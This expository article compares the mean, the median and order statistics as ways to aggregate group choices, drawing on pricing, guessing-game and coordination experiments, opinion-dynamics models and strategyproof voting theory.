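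So the amplified effect of a fixed share of naive players can't explain the whole gap. By Fehr and Tyran's measure, 49 per cent of the students formed rational expectations under substitutes but only 26 per cent did under complements. They suggest that errors are easier to notice under substitutes, where sensible players act very differently from naive ones and naive play costs more. Under complements the two kinds of player behave alike, so a naive player has little reason to learn.

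A group may also behave as if it had many naive members when it has few. In a 2001 experiment described in Fehr and Tyran's earlier paper, groups of four again had to lower their prices, this time from an average of 18 to 6. When the payoff tables showed nominal amounts, groups of four people adjusted slowly. But when one person played with three computers, and knew they would respond optimally, prices adjusted very quickly. Most people could evidently read the tables, but they kept their prices high because they expected others to misread them.

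Later experiments suggest that complementarity is only one of the causes. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that some entries in the payoff tables drew players' attention and contributed to the difference. Changing these focal points reduced the gap in initial price adjustment between complements and substitutes by 59 per cent.

Funaki, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Price stickiness and strategic uncertainty*, ran a simpler version with 270 students in Tokyo, in groups of five. They marked the most profitable price for each average of the others' prices, so nobody had to calculate it. Prices were slow to adjust only under complements, and only when the equilibrium price fell from 15 to 7, not when it rose. In the original payoff tables, charging too little reduced payoffs more than charging too much. A control treatment with symmetric payoffs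 showed that complementarity alone did not cause the delay. One possible reason is that near the equilibrium in this experiment, the best response moved by only about half as much as the others' average, and at *r* = 0.5 the formula gives at most a doubling. By their account, the best response in Fehr and Tyran's games moved by roughly as much as the average, except close to the equilibrium.

### How large must the group be?

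Under substitutes, errors can offset each other only when there are several players. Hanaki, Sutan and Willinger (2016), in *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games*, looked for the group size at which this begins to matter. They put 1,153 students in groups of two to 16 and paid €8 to the player in each group whose number was closest to a personal target. The target was 20 plus two thirds of the average of the others' numbers under complements, and 100 minus two thirds of that average under substitutes. In both games, the equilibrium is for everyone to choose 60.

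Players who choose at random from 0 to 100 average 50. A player who expects this average chooses 53.3 under complements and 66.7 under substitutes. A more sophisticated player expects a mixture of these two kinds of player. If the mixture has two players of the second kind for every random player, its average is 52.2 under complements, where both kinds are below 60. Under substitutes they are on opposite sides of 60, so their errors partly cancel and the average is 61.1. The sophisticated player's best response is then 54.8 under complements and 59.3 under substitutes. The errors can't cancel this way with only one opponent, because there is no mixture to average over.

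Hanaki and colleagues measured how far the median choice was from 60 in each game. The table shows the distance under complements divided by the distance under substitutes.

| Players in the group | Ratio of distances from 60 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1.74 |
| 6 | 2.88 |
| 8 | 3.00 |
| 16 | 2.21 |

The difference was statistically significant in groups of five or more players, although the theory had predicted it for groups of three or more. Fehr and Tyran found a clear difference in groups of four, but their students had already played together for 15 periods. The students in this experiment played each game once and weren't told any results between games.

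Fehr and Tyran, Funaki and colleagues, and Hanaki and colleagues all tied payoffs to the average of the other players. Their results are therefore evidence about whether players amplify each other's errors when payoffs depend on a mean, but not about whether a median would have prevented that amplification.

### Stubborn members of a network

In a social network, people respond to the few they listen to and may never see the whole group's aggregate. In a standard model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each member repeatedly replaces their number with a weighted average of the numbers of those they listen to, possibly including themselves. Nobody has a preferred number to return to, so this is like the case *r* = 1. A member who never changes their number eventually brings everyone else to it, however extreme it is, if all the others listen to that member directly or through a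 chain of people.

Suppose the ninth player in the earlier example always stays at 100, while the other eight start between 18 and 28. If the eight repeatedly switch to the mean of all nine, they are at 31.6 after one round, 76.3 after ten and 99.8 after 50. If they switch to the median, they all go to 24 and stay there.

In *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics*, Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019) proposed the median version as a more realistic model of how opinions spread. Each member moves to a *weighted median*, a number with at most half of the member's weight on lower numbers and at most half on higher ones. In their example four-person network, an outsider manipulates one member's opinion. The other three follow that opinion to any position under averaging, but under the weighted median they stay where they are when it jumps from 7 to 10.

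Mei, Hendrickx and colleagues (2022) point out in *Convergence, Consensus and Dissensus in the Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* that members of a median network can only adopt numbers that somebody already holds. They also identify groups that can resist outside influence, called *cohesive sets*, in which each member gives at least half of their weight to people within the group. Once all the members agree on a number, none of them will change it. The eight ordinary players are such a set, since each gives eight ninths of their weight to the eight and one ninth to the outlier.

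The same property can work in the outlier's favour. Anyone who gives more than half of their weight to people who hold *b* will adopt *b*, which may then lead someone else to adopt it. For example, in a line of 1,000 people, the first might be stubborn at 100, while each of the others gives 60 per cent of their weight to the person in front and 40 per cent to themselves. The second person moves to 100, then the third, and eventually the whole line, even though only 0.1 per cent of the group is stubborn. The median resists outliers that hold less than half of the weight, but in a network this limit applies to each member's own weights, so a small minority can take over if it is well placed.

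Mei and colleagues found that the median of a group's answers predicted its members' next answers better than the mean did. They used data from online experiments in which groups of six estimated the number of coloured dots in an image, or the share of it that was a certain colour. Everyone answered each question three times and saw all six answers after each round. Mei and colleagues predicted each person's third answer from the group's second answers. For the dot-counting questions, the typical error was 7.1 per cent when they used the median, 46 per cent lower than when they used the mean. For the colour questions, the error was 50 per cent lower with the median than with the mean.

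The comparison gives the median a slight advantage. Six answers have two middle values, and Mei and colleagues chose the one closer to the person's previous answer, while the averaging prediction ignored that answer. But the median also predicted better when they assumed in both models that people partly kept their earlier opinions. The data concern ordinary disagreement about dots, so they are weaker evidence about how people respond to someone who is deliberately extreme.

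Real groups may contain both people who average and people who take medians. Cheng and Mei (2026), in *Equilibria and Consensus in Mixed Weighted-Average and Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics*, analysed such mixed networks, in which each member also keeps part of their current number at every step. They extended the idea of a cohesive set: a median member must still give at least half of their weight to the set, but an averaging member must give all of it. The network reaches agreement from every starting point exactly when every two such sets share a member. Turning median members into averaging ones never creates a new cohesive set, so a network that was guaranteed to reach agreement still is. In simulated networks of 100 people, agreement was at least as frequent when more members averaged.

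If one player is stubborn, the group can only agree on that player's number, so agreement is not always welcome. A player who listens to nobody else is a cohesive set of one, and the others can hold out only if they contain another cohesive set. Suppose that three of the eight ordinary players average and five take medians. The five give five ninths of their weight to each other, which is more than half, so once they agree on 24 they stay there, while the three who average settle at 36.7. If one of the five switches to averaging, the remaining four give each other only four ninths of their weight. No set can then hold out, and all eight eventually move to the stubborn player's 100.

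## What have guessing and coordination experiments found?

The pricing and target games described so far all tied payoffs to an average. To find out what a median would change, Duffy and Nagel (1997), in *On the Robustness of Behaviour in Experimental "Beauty Contest" Games*, compared groups playing the guessing game with a target based on the average or the median. They added a third version in which the highest guess alone set the target. Other experiments paid players to stay close to their group's lowest or middle number. The outliers in all these games were ordinary players who guessed high, lost patience or played safe, rather than people planted by the experimenters.

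### Why zero is the only equilibrium

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) tested a version of the guessing game in which the target is *p* times the mean guess and everyone knows *p* in advance. Only the player closest to the target wins a fixed prize, and players who tie share it.

Suppose *p* is one half. The mean can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 50, and a guess above 50 never does better than 50. If everyone rules out those guesses, the mean can't exceed 50 and the target can't exceed 25. The next two steps rule out guesses above 12.5 and then 6.25. After ten steps only guesses below 0.1 remain, and 0 is the only guess that is never ruled out.

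Nagel also gives a shorter proof, which covers players who choose different numbers. Half the mean is always below the highest positive guess, so whoever made that guess would have a better chance of winning with a lower one.

The elimination argument also works for the median and the maximum, because neither can exceed 50 if nobody guesses above 50. But a player needs to trust fewer of the others when the target is half the median. In a group of 15, any eight players who guess 50 or less keep the median at or below 50, whatever the other seven do. If those eight choose 50 and the other seven choose 100, the mean is 73.3. So a player who trusts only eight of the others to rule out high guesses can still take the next step of the elimination in the median game, but not in the mean game.

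Most people don't reason this way. Nagel proposed that players start from 50, the average of random guesses, and then take a few steps of reasoning. When *p* is one half, one step leads to a guess of 25, two steps to 12.5, and three to 6.25. A player who stops after two steps may be capable of going further but expects that the others won't.

### High guesses in the last round

Nagel ran ten sessions, each with 15 to 18 students who played four rounds. Three sessions used a target of half the mean, four used two thirds and three used four thirds. After each round, Nagel wrote all the guesses, their mean and the target on the blackboard. The winner of each round received 20 Deutschmarks, about $13 at the time.

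No student guessed 0 in the first round of the sessions with a target of half or two thirds of the mean. In the half-mean sessions, the first-round guesses had a mean of 27 and a median of 17, so the best guess would have been about 13.5. After that, 135 of the 144 changes from one round to the next were decreases. By the fourth round, more than half of the students guessed below 1, although only three out of 48 chose 0. Guesses fell more slowly with a target of two thirds, where only one student out of 67 guessed below 1 in the fourth round.

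The table shows the mean and median guess in the three half-mean sessions.

| Round | Session 1: mean | Session 1: median | Session 2: mean | Session 2: median | Session 3: mean | Session 3: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.7 | 17 | 33.2 | 30 | 24.2 | 14 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 7 | 12.1 | 10 | 10.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 3 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 2 | 13.0 | 0.57 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

The median fell in every round of every session. The mean rose in the last round of two sessions because a few students chose very high numbers. In a group of this size, a single guess of 100 adds about six points to the mean, which is enough to explain the rise in the first session but not the whole rise in the second.

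Because of that rise, the target in the second session jumped from 1.9 in the third round to 6.5 in the fourth. If the target had been half the median, the same guesses would have put it at about 0.3. Students who correctly predicted where most of the group was heading therefore guessed too low to win.

High guesses affect the mean more as the group approaches 0, because low guesses can no longer offset them. When most guesses are around 50, some players are too high and others too low. When most guesses are around 1, a player can be at most one point too low but as many as 99 points too high.

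The experiment ended before the others could respond to the last round, but earlier rounds suggest what they might have done. Nagel expressed each guess as a fraction of the previous round's mean and looked at how students changed their fractions after a round in which they won nothing. On average, 73 per cent of the changes were in the direction that would have helped in the round just played, with students usually lowering a fraction that had been too high or raising one that had been too low. A burst of high guesses leaves most players below the target, so many of them would probably have raised their fractions in the next round.

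In the sessions with a target of four thirds of the mean, some students deliberately acted as outliers. Everyone choosing 0 is still an equilibrium, but so is everyone choosing 100, and guesses rose towards 100. The median guess was 100 in both of the last two rounds, and 68 per cent of students chose 100 in the fourth. Some of the others wrote that they were trying to bring the mean back down.

A few extreme players had little chance of changing anyone's best response. These groups had 17 members on average. If 13 of them choose 100 and four choose 0, the mean is 76.5 and the target is 102, so 100 is still the best guess. If a fifth player switches from 100 to 0, the target falls to 94. The majority had some protection because, when everyone chooses 100, the target is well above 100, the highest number allowed.

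### Half the mean, half the median and half the maximum

Duffy and Nagel suspected that high guesses also affected players who never made one. A student who can work out that everyone should choose 0, but who expects a few wild guesses, has good reason to guess above 0. That student would look like someone who had reasoned only a step or two. If they were right, the less weight an aggregate gives to wild guesses, the closer to 0 the group should guess.

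To test this, Duffy and Nagel recruited undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh for 12 sessions. The target was half the median in four sessions, half the mean in another four and half the maximum in the rest. For each target, three sessions lasted four rounds and one lasted ten. Each student took part in only one session and had no experience of the game. As in Nagel's experiment, they saw all the guesses after each round.

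The three games have the same equilibrium, but it is less secure in the maximum game. Suppose 15 players are all at 0 and one moves to 60.

| Target | New target | Distance of the player at 60 | Distance of the players at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Half the mean | 2 | 58 | 2 |
| Half the maximum | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In the median and mean games, the player who moved loses a share of the prize. In the maximum game, all 15 players still tie, so that player loses nothing by moving. If the target were instead any fraction of the maximum between one half and 1, the player who moved would be closest to it and win outright. Duffy and Nagel note that the maximum game then has no equilibrium in which each player chooses a definite number.

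First-round guesses did not differ significantly between the median and mean games, so players did not at first treat the median as safer than the mean. Guesses in the two games diverged only after players had seen some results. First-round guesses were higher in the maximum game, perhaps because players there started their reasoning from 100, the largest possible maximum, instead of 50.

Duffy and Nagel measured the percentage change in each session's median guess from the first round to the fourth. The median guess fell most in the median game, less in the mean game and least in the maximum game, and both differences were statistically significant. A few high guesses barely affect a median, so the smaller fall in the mean game implies that ordinary players there were guessing higher than those in the median game.

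Part of the difference could arise even if players didn't worry about wild guesses, because the same first-round guesses produce different targets in the two games. In the first round, Nagel's students had a mean guess of 27 and a median of 17, which would give a target of 13.5 in the mean game and 8.5 in the median game. If everyone in the second round reasoned two steps and guessed a quarter of the group's previous figure, they would choose 6.8 in the mean game and 4.3 in the median game, a lower guess from the same amount of reasoning.

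This fits another of Duffy and Nagel's results. They classified guesses by how many steps of reasoning each guess implied, starting from the previous round's mean, median or maximum. Over the first four rounds, the share of guesses that implied the most steps did not differ significantly between the games.

In the early rounds of the maximum game, most players found they had guessed below the target. Most of them responded by aiming higher relative to the last maximum. This was sensible, since one guess of 80 sets a target of 40 even if everyone else guesses 5. It also made the group's guesses fall more slowly than in the other games.

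The ten-round sessions ended in the same order, with the median guess closest to 0 in the median game and furthest from it in the maximum game. In the median game, the target fell steadily and players appeared to reason further ahead in the last four rounds. In the mean game, one or a few extreme guesses occasionally interrupted the fall. But there was only one ten-round session of each game, so a single unusual group could account for any of these differences. The four-round comparison is stronger, but it still has only four sessions per game, including the first four rounds of the ten-round session.

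Duffy and Nagel's experiment is better evidence about how players respond to an aggregate that outliers can move than about framing. They call it a test of framing because all three games have the same equilibrium, but framing usually means describing the same problem in different words. These games were different problems for any player who expected the others to choose numbers above 0.

Changing the size of the group also changes one player's influence on the mean. A player who moves from 0 to 100 raises the mean by 33 points in a group of three, compared with 14 points in a group of seven. Teck-Hua Ho, Keith Weigelt and Colin Camerer found that guesses in the mean game approached equilibrium more slowly in groups of three than in groups of seven. Duffy and Nagel suggest that small groups resemble their maximum game.

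### Spoilers in newspaper contests

In 1997, three publications invited their readers to play the guessing game with a target of two thirds of the mean. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) analyses the roughly 7,900 entries. Readers had a week or more to think and could discuss the contest with anyone. They also competed for larger prizes than students usually do; the *Financial Times* offered two return flights to New York or Chicago.

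| Publication | Entries | Mean | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* (UK) | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 |
| *Expansión* (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (Germany) | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

Some readers tried to manipulate the result. In the *Expansión* contest, one reader started an email chain letter asking friends to enter 100 and pass the request on, telling them only that they would be taking part in an economic experiment. The reader presumably planned to enter a fairly high number and win once the friends had raised the mean. Nagel and colleagues know of attempts to form coalitions in all three contests, but judged that these had little impact apart from producing more entries of 100 than they expected.

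The size of the contest makes this judgment plausible. To raise the *Expansión* target from about 17 to 18, the organiser would have needed 76 additional entries of 100. Raising it to 25 would have taken 712. One player in a group of 15 can move half the mean by more than three points, but a chain letter would have to reach many people to have the same effect in a contest with thousands of entries.

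Changing who wins a contest is much easier than moving the crowd's average, so a handful of people can manipulate who gets the prize even when the average is reliable. The winning guess in the *Expansión* contest was within about a hundredth of a point of the target. Ten extra entries of 100 would have raised the target by 0.13 points, which could easily have given the prize to someone else.

The number of entries also overstates the number of independent players. About 1 per cent of the entries in *Expansión* came from people who submitted several numbers, and one schoolteacher invited over 100 students to enter the German contest. Nagel and colleagues warn that a very determined person could significantly affect such a contest by sending in many entries.

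These contests show that some readers allowed for less sophisticated players. Nagel and colleagues drew a random sample of 50 comments from German entrants who had worked out the equilibrium. Only 21 of those entrants chose a number from 0 to 1. The other 29 chose higher numbers, mostly below 10. Each contest had a single round, so the results can't show how players respond to spoilers over time. None of the contests used a median.

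A school class that entered the German contest shows why working out the equilibrium wasn't enough. According to the class's account, reprinted in the teaching newsletter Classroom Expernomics (1999), the pupils realised they could keep multiplying by two thirds, then disagreed about how many other readers would notice this. One pupil supposed that the magazine's readers were quite sophisticated. The class entered 0.0228623, which was more than 14 points too low.

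Another reader took a better approach and ran a trial contest online with 150 participants, where the winning number was 14.81. The reader entered a slightly lower number, 14.2, in the real contest, where the winning number was 14.7. Apparently 150 people were enough to predict the mean of 2,728, including any spoilers in each group.

### When one cautious player sets the result

The guessing game has the same equilibrium for every group, but many real groups could settle on any of several conventions, some better than others. The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied which one groups settle on, using games in which players choose a level of effort from 1 to 7. Everyone benefits when a figure calculated from the group's choices is high, and each player loses money by choosing a level different from that figure.

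In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), the group's figure was the minimum, *m*. A player who chose *x* earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.10m − 0.10(x − m).

This game models a team that can't finish until its slowest member does. Each step of effort beyond the slowest member's is wasted and costs ten cents. A player's best response is always to match the lowest number chosen by the others, so all the players choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whatever the number. Each player earns $1.30 if they all choose 7 and $0.70 if they all choose 1.

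Choosing 7 is the best plan only for a player who is confident about everyone else. It pays $1.30 if nobody goes lower, but ten cents if a single player chooses 1. Choosing 1 pays $0.70 for certain. Suppose that each of the other players independently chooses 7 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise. In a group of *n*, choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff only when

q^(n−1) > 1/2.

*q* has to be more than 50 per cent with one partner and more than 95 per cent in a group of 15. Even if people in the larger group are just as cooperative, it is more likely to contain at least one cautious player.

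Van Huyck and colleagues ran the game with 107 students in seven groups of 14 to 16. The groups played ten rounds, and after each one the students learned only their own group's minimum. In the first round, 31 per cent of the students chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1, but no group had a minimum above 4. The students who had chosen high numbers lost money and then chose lower ones. By the tenth round 72 per cent chose 1, although everyone would have earned almost twice as much if they had all chosen 7.

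The result depended on the size of the group and the cost of wasted effort. Most pairs of students who stayed together over several rounds reached 7. Most students in the large groups also chose 7 when the experimenters removed the cost of exceeding the minimum. The students evidently understood which outcome was best, but the risk that someone else would choose a lower number held them back.

### When the first median persists

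In 1991, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil replaced the minimum with the median. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, groups of nine played for ten rounds. In the main version, a player who chose *x* when the group's median was *M* earned

0.60 + 0.10M − 0.05(M − x)².

As before, any shared number from 1 to 7 is an equilibrium, and agreement pays from $0.70 to $1.30. But a single player has a very different effect, as the table shows for a group of nine that has already agreed on a number.

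| What one player does | Aggregate | Payoff to that player | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops to 1 when the others choose 7 | Minimum | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| Drops to 1 when the others choose 7 | Median | −$0.50 | $1.30 |
| Rises to 7 when the others choose 1 | Minimum | $0.10 | $0.70 |
| Rises to 7 when the others choose 1 | Median | −$1.10 | $0.70 |

Once a group has reached 7, a player who drops to 1 costs each of the others $1.20 if payoffs depend on the minimum choice. If payoffs depend on the median, only the player who dropped earns less, so the group is much safer.

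But none of the groups in the main version started at 7. Their first medians were 4 or 5, and each group still had the same median in the tenth round. The players quickly learned to match the median and stayed there, earning $1.00 or $1.10 a round when they could have earned $1.30.

The payoffs explain why no player led the group to a higher number. If a group has settled at 4 and one player tries 7, the median stays at 4 and that player's payoff falls from $1.00 to $0.55. The same happens if two, three or four players try it together. A fifth would raise the median to 7, and all five would then earn $1.30. The four still at 4 would get $0.85 and would have good reason to follow. But the players can't talk to each other, so five of them have no way to arrange this, and any who move early earn less.

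The median thus makes it as hard for a lone player to improve a convention as to sabotage it. In Galton's argument about juries and councils, this was an advantage. In the effort game, it kept the group at 4 or 5 even though everybody would prefer to be at 7.

Nagel cites work by Gerard Cachon and Colin Camerer that found similar behavior in other players of a median game. Players who had been below the median usually increased their effort, and those above it usually reduced it. The median stayed constant and did not approach the best equilibrium.

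### Which way the group drifts

The minimum and median games both have more than one equilibrium, so equilibrium theory alone can't explain why choices fell to the lowest option in the minimum game but stayed near their starting point in the median game. Vincent Crawford's *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games* (1995) explains the difference through learning. In outline, players move from their own last choice towards the group's last figure, but their expectations differ, so their choices still vary. Whether this variation moves the group depends on whether the group's figure is the minimum or the median.

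In a simplified version, every player aims for the group's last figure and misses by a random amount, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of σ. Misses above and below the middle balance on average, so the median has no tendency to rise or fall. The minimum, however, is always set by the player who misses furthest on the low side. Everyone then aims for that lower number in the next round, and some players miss low again.

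| Players in the group | Average fall in the minimum per round | Average change in the median per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0 |
| 9 | 1.49σ | 0 |
| 15 | 1.74σ | 0 |

The fall is three times as large in a group of 15 as in a pair. As players learn what to expect from each other, σ shrinks and the movement stops. If σ starts at 1 and halves every round, the minimum in a group of 15 falls by about 3.5 in total, enough to take a group from 4 almost to the bottom of the scale. The median stays close to where it began, apart from some chance movement in the early rounds.

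Order statistics between the minimum and the median drift at intermediate speeds. In a group of 15, the second-lowest number falls by an average of 1.25σ a round and the fourth-lowest by 0.71σ. Ignoring only the most cautious player therefore slows the decline without stopping it. The drift reverses above the median, so the numbers in a group that followed its fourth-highest number would tend to climb.

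The simplified model doesn't explain why fixed pairs reached 7, since it predicts a slow decline for them too. A likely reason is that players in a pair can deliberately influence each other. A player who stays at a high number for a few rounds gives the partner a chance to move up to it, and only that one person has to respond. In a group of 15, staying at a high number works only if all 14 others respond.

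The groups in these comparisons played under one aggregate throughout. In *Coordination and Transfer* (2018), David Cooper and Van Huyck studied players who faced a random sequence of games with different order statistics. Their choices depended less on the order statistic than those of players who always had the same one. Part of the difference in play under a minimum and a median therefore comes from repeated experience with one rule, and a group that has just switched from one to the other may keep its old habits for a while.

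## Do players gain by exaggerating?

In the guessing and effort games, players wanted to be close to a target based on the group's choices. Committee members usually want the group's figure to be close to their own peak, and an extreme report can move it closer. Suppose three people with peaks of 30, 40 and 50 set a budget by taking the mean of their reports on a scale from 0 to 100. Honest reports give 40. If the first player reports 0 and the others stay honest, the mean is 90/3 = 30, which is the first player's peak.

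Under a mean, a player can calculate the best exaggeration. In a group of *n*, a player with a peak of *b* gets exactly *b* by reporting

nb − (the sum of the others' reports),

provided that this number is on the scale. If it is below the bottom of the scale, the best report is the bottom, and if it is above the top, the best report is the top. Unless a player's peak is at one end of the scale, honesty is therefore the best response only when the others' reports already average to that peak.

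### Why honesty is safe under the median

The median of 30, 40 and 50 is also 40, but the first player can't lower it. Any report from 0 to 40 leaves it at 40, and any higher report raises it.

The same argument works in every odd-sized group. If the others' reports are fixed and a player's peak is below the median when that player is honest, switching to another report below the median doesn't change it, because the number of reports on each side stays the same. A report above the median can only leave it unchanged or raise it, further from the player's peak. Similarly, a player whose peak is above the median can only leave it unchanged or lower it by misreporting. A player whose peak is the median already has the best possible result. So nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A rule with this property is called *strategyproof*. The argument also applies to every other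 order statistic, such as the second-lowest report.

The median removes the incentive to exaggerate only if players have single-peaked preferences. Suppose that in the nine-player example a bridge repair costs 18 and a new bridge costs 25. One player likes the repair best and the new bridge second, and sees no use for a sum in between. If this player honestly reports 18, the median is 24, which is enough only for the repair, and the rest is wasted. If the player reports 100 instead, the median rises to 25, which is enough for the new bridge.

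Players must also care only about the result. Someone who wants to impress supporters with a bold demand may report 100 even though it doesn't move the median.

In an even-sized group, players can again gain a little by exaggerating if the median is the average of the two middle reports. Without the player at 32, the median is 23, halfway between 22 and 24. The player at 24 can raise it to 23.5 by reporting 25. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports removes this incentive, because the result is then a single report at a fixed rank.

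Players can't gain by misreporting together either. To raise the nine players' median above 24, at least one of the five with peaks of 24 or less has to report a number above 24, and that player prefers 24 to anything higher. A side payment could change this. The player at 32 might pay the player at 24 to report 100, which would raise the median to 25.

Strategyproofness means that a player never does worse by reporting honestly than by misreporting, but misreporting doesn't always leave a player worse off. If all nine players report 90, the median is 90 and no player can change it alone, so this is an equilibrium even though everyone would prefer 32. In a large group, most players have little effect on the median, so they can often misreport without consequences.

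### Moulin's phantom reports

Some rules besides the median and the other order statistics are strategyproof. For example, a committee could add some fixed numbers, called *phantom reports*, to the real reports and take the median of the whole list. Players still gain nothing by misreporting, because the proof above doesn't depend on where the other numbers come from.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that this method produces every strategyproof rule that asks players only for their peaks and treats them all alike. In the version given by Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, such a rule for *n* players always has the form

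result = median(r₁, …, rₙ, α₀, α₁, …, αₙ),

where the *r*s are the players' reports and the *α*s are *n* + 1 phantom reports, fixed in advance.

Under a strategyproof rule, a player who reports less than the result could report the bottom of the scale without changing it, and one who reports more could report the top. The rule is therefore determined by its results when every player reports the bottom or the top. If the rule treats players alike, those results depend only on how many players report the top. That count can be anything from 0 to *n*, so *n* + 1 values describe the whole rule. The phantom α₍k₎ is the result when *k* players report the top and the others report the bottom.

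Suppose the committee also respects unanimity, meaning it adopts any figure that everyone reports. Then α₀ must be the bottom of the scale and αₙ the top. These two cancel out, which leaves *n* − 1 phantoms. The table shows some possible rules for the nine players on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Position of the eight phantoms | Rule | Result for the nine players |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 0 and four at 100 | Ordinary median | 24 |
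| All at 0 | Lowest report | 18 |
| All at 100 | Highest report | 32 |
| All at 30 | 30, unless all nine reports are on the same side of it | 30 |
| At equal steps: 11.1, 22.2, …, 88.9 | Median pulled towards the middle of the scale | 26 |

The fourth rule suits a committee that wants to keep last year's budget of 30 unless everyone agrees on the direction of a change.

The theorem assumes that players could have any single-peaked preferences. If players must be indifferent between results equally far from their peak, such as 20 and 28 for a peak of 24, there are fewer situations in which someone might gain. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that more rules are then strategyproof, including some whose results jump at certain points.

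### From honest reports to order statistics

Suppose that the scale has no ends and that, as in the proof about breakdown points, the result must rise by the same amount when all players add that amount to their reports. Then no phantom can be at an ordinary number such as 30. With all eight phantoms at 30, the nine players get 30. If they all add 1 to their reports, eight of them are still below 30 and one is still above it, so the result is still 30 when it should be 31.

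Any other phantom at a finite number causes the same problem, because some set of reports makes it the median, and shifting all the reports by a small enough amount then leaves the result unchanged. Each phantom must therefore be infinitely low or infinitely high. If *j* of the eight are low, they come first in the sorted list of 17 numbers, so the median, the ninth number, is the (9 − *j*)th-lowest report. A strategyproof rule that treats players alike, respects unanimity and follows common shifts must therefore be an order statistic.

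Jennings and colleagues derive the same rules from a stronger requirement, that the result must keep its place among the reports when the scale changes in any way that preserves order, such as from linear to logarithmic. Saporiti (2007), in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains*, derives them under a different restriction on preferences. He calls them "positional dictators" because the result is always the choice of the player at a fixed position in the order.

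One player can pull the lowest report down, or the highest one up, without limit. A committee that wants to limit every player's influence must therefore reject these two rules. With nine players, that leaves seven order statistics, of which the median withstands the most outliers. Looking for rules that encourage honest reports and looking for rules that protect against a wild one thus lead to the same rules, although the two arguments are independent. A trimmed mean that averages several reports also withstands one outlier, but players can sometimes gain by misreporting because it is not an order statistic.

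### When everyone exaggerates under the mean

In the opening example, the first player's report of 0 was a best response to honest reports, but the others can exaggerate too. The three players are in equilibrium when they report 0, 20 and 100. The mean is then 40, the same as with honest reports, so nobody gains. But any player who reported honestly while the other two kept exaggerating would get a worse result.

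With nine players, the exaggerations don't cancel exactly. The players at 28 and 32 each report 100, and the six players with peaks from 18 to 25 report 0. The player at 26 reports 34, which brings the total to 234 and the mean to 26, compared with 24 if everyone had reported honestly.

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that there is only one equilibrium result. In equilibrium, everyone with a peak above the result reports the top of the scale, and everyone with a peak below it reports the bottom. For the nine players, a result of 25 is too low, because three of them have higher peaks and their reports of 100 make the mean at least 33.3. A result of 28 is too high, because only two players have peaks of 28 or more, and with the other seven reporting 0, the mean can't exceed 22.2. As the result rises, the number of players with peaks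 above it can only fall, so only one result can equal the mean of the reports it leads to.

The result is also the median of the players' peaks and *n* − 1 phantoms at equal steps, as in the last row of the table above. The steps are equal because each phantom is the mean when some players want 100 and the rest want 0, so that nobody can exaggerate. For example, when three players want 100 and six want 0, the mean is 33.3, which is the third phantom. A committee could therefore ask for honest reports, use this phantom rule, and get 26, the same result as under the mean with exaggeration. It would also learn what its members wanted.

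Under the mean, the equilibrium reports show only which players have peaks above 26 and which have peaks below it, not how far away those peaks are. The same nine reports could come from groups whose honest reports would average anywhere from about 9 to 42.

In equilibrium, an extreme player may have no more power than a moderate player on the same side. If the ninth player's peak is 100 instead of 32, the honest mean rises to 31.6, but the equilibrium result is still 26, because that player was already reporting 100. This protection against extreme players depends on the scale. The table shows how the equilibrium result changes for the original nine peaks when only the top of the scale changes. Honest reports would give 24 each time.

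| Scale | Players who report 0 | Players who report the top | Remaining player's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 0 to 100 | 6 | 2 | 34 | 26 |
| 0 to 200 | 7 | 1 | 52 | 28 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 8 | 0 | 288 | 32 |

On the widest scale, the player with the highest peak can bring the mean exactly to that peak. The other eight can lower their reports only to 0, which is 18 to 28 points below their peaks, while the ninth can raise theirs by hundreds of points. If the ninth player's peak is instead 1,000, the mean is 111.1, not far below the honest mean of 131.6. With no limits in either direction, there is no equilibrium, because each player can always answer the others' reports with one that brings the mean to their own peak.

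In large groups, the gap between the equilibrium and the honest mean has a firm limit. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, measure the scale from 0 to 1. They show that if the average peak is μ, the equilibrium result *y* satisfies

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ.

For a result of 0.7, about 70 per cent of the players must have peaks of at least 0.7, so the average peak can't be below 0.49. The range of possible results is widest, from 0.29 to 0.71, when the average peak is 0.5. The largest possible gap between the result and the average peak is 0.25, which can occur only when that average is 0.25 or 0.75. For example, if half of the peaks are at 0 and half at 0.5, the average is 0.25 but the result is 0.5.

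The exaggerations cancel out less well when most players are near one end of the scale. In an example from Renault and Trannoy, 40 per cent of the peaks are at 0.4 and the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4. The average peak is 0.28, but the equilibrium result under the mean is 0.4. The median peak, 0.33, is closer to the average.

In equilibrium, no group of players can gain by coordinating their reports, because those who want a lower result already report 0 and those who want a higher one already report the maximum.

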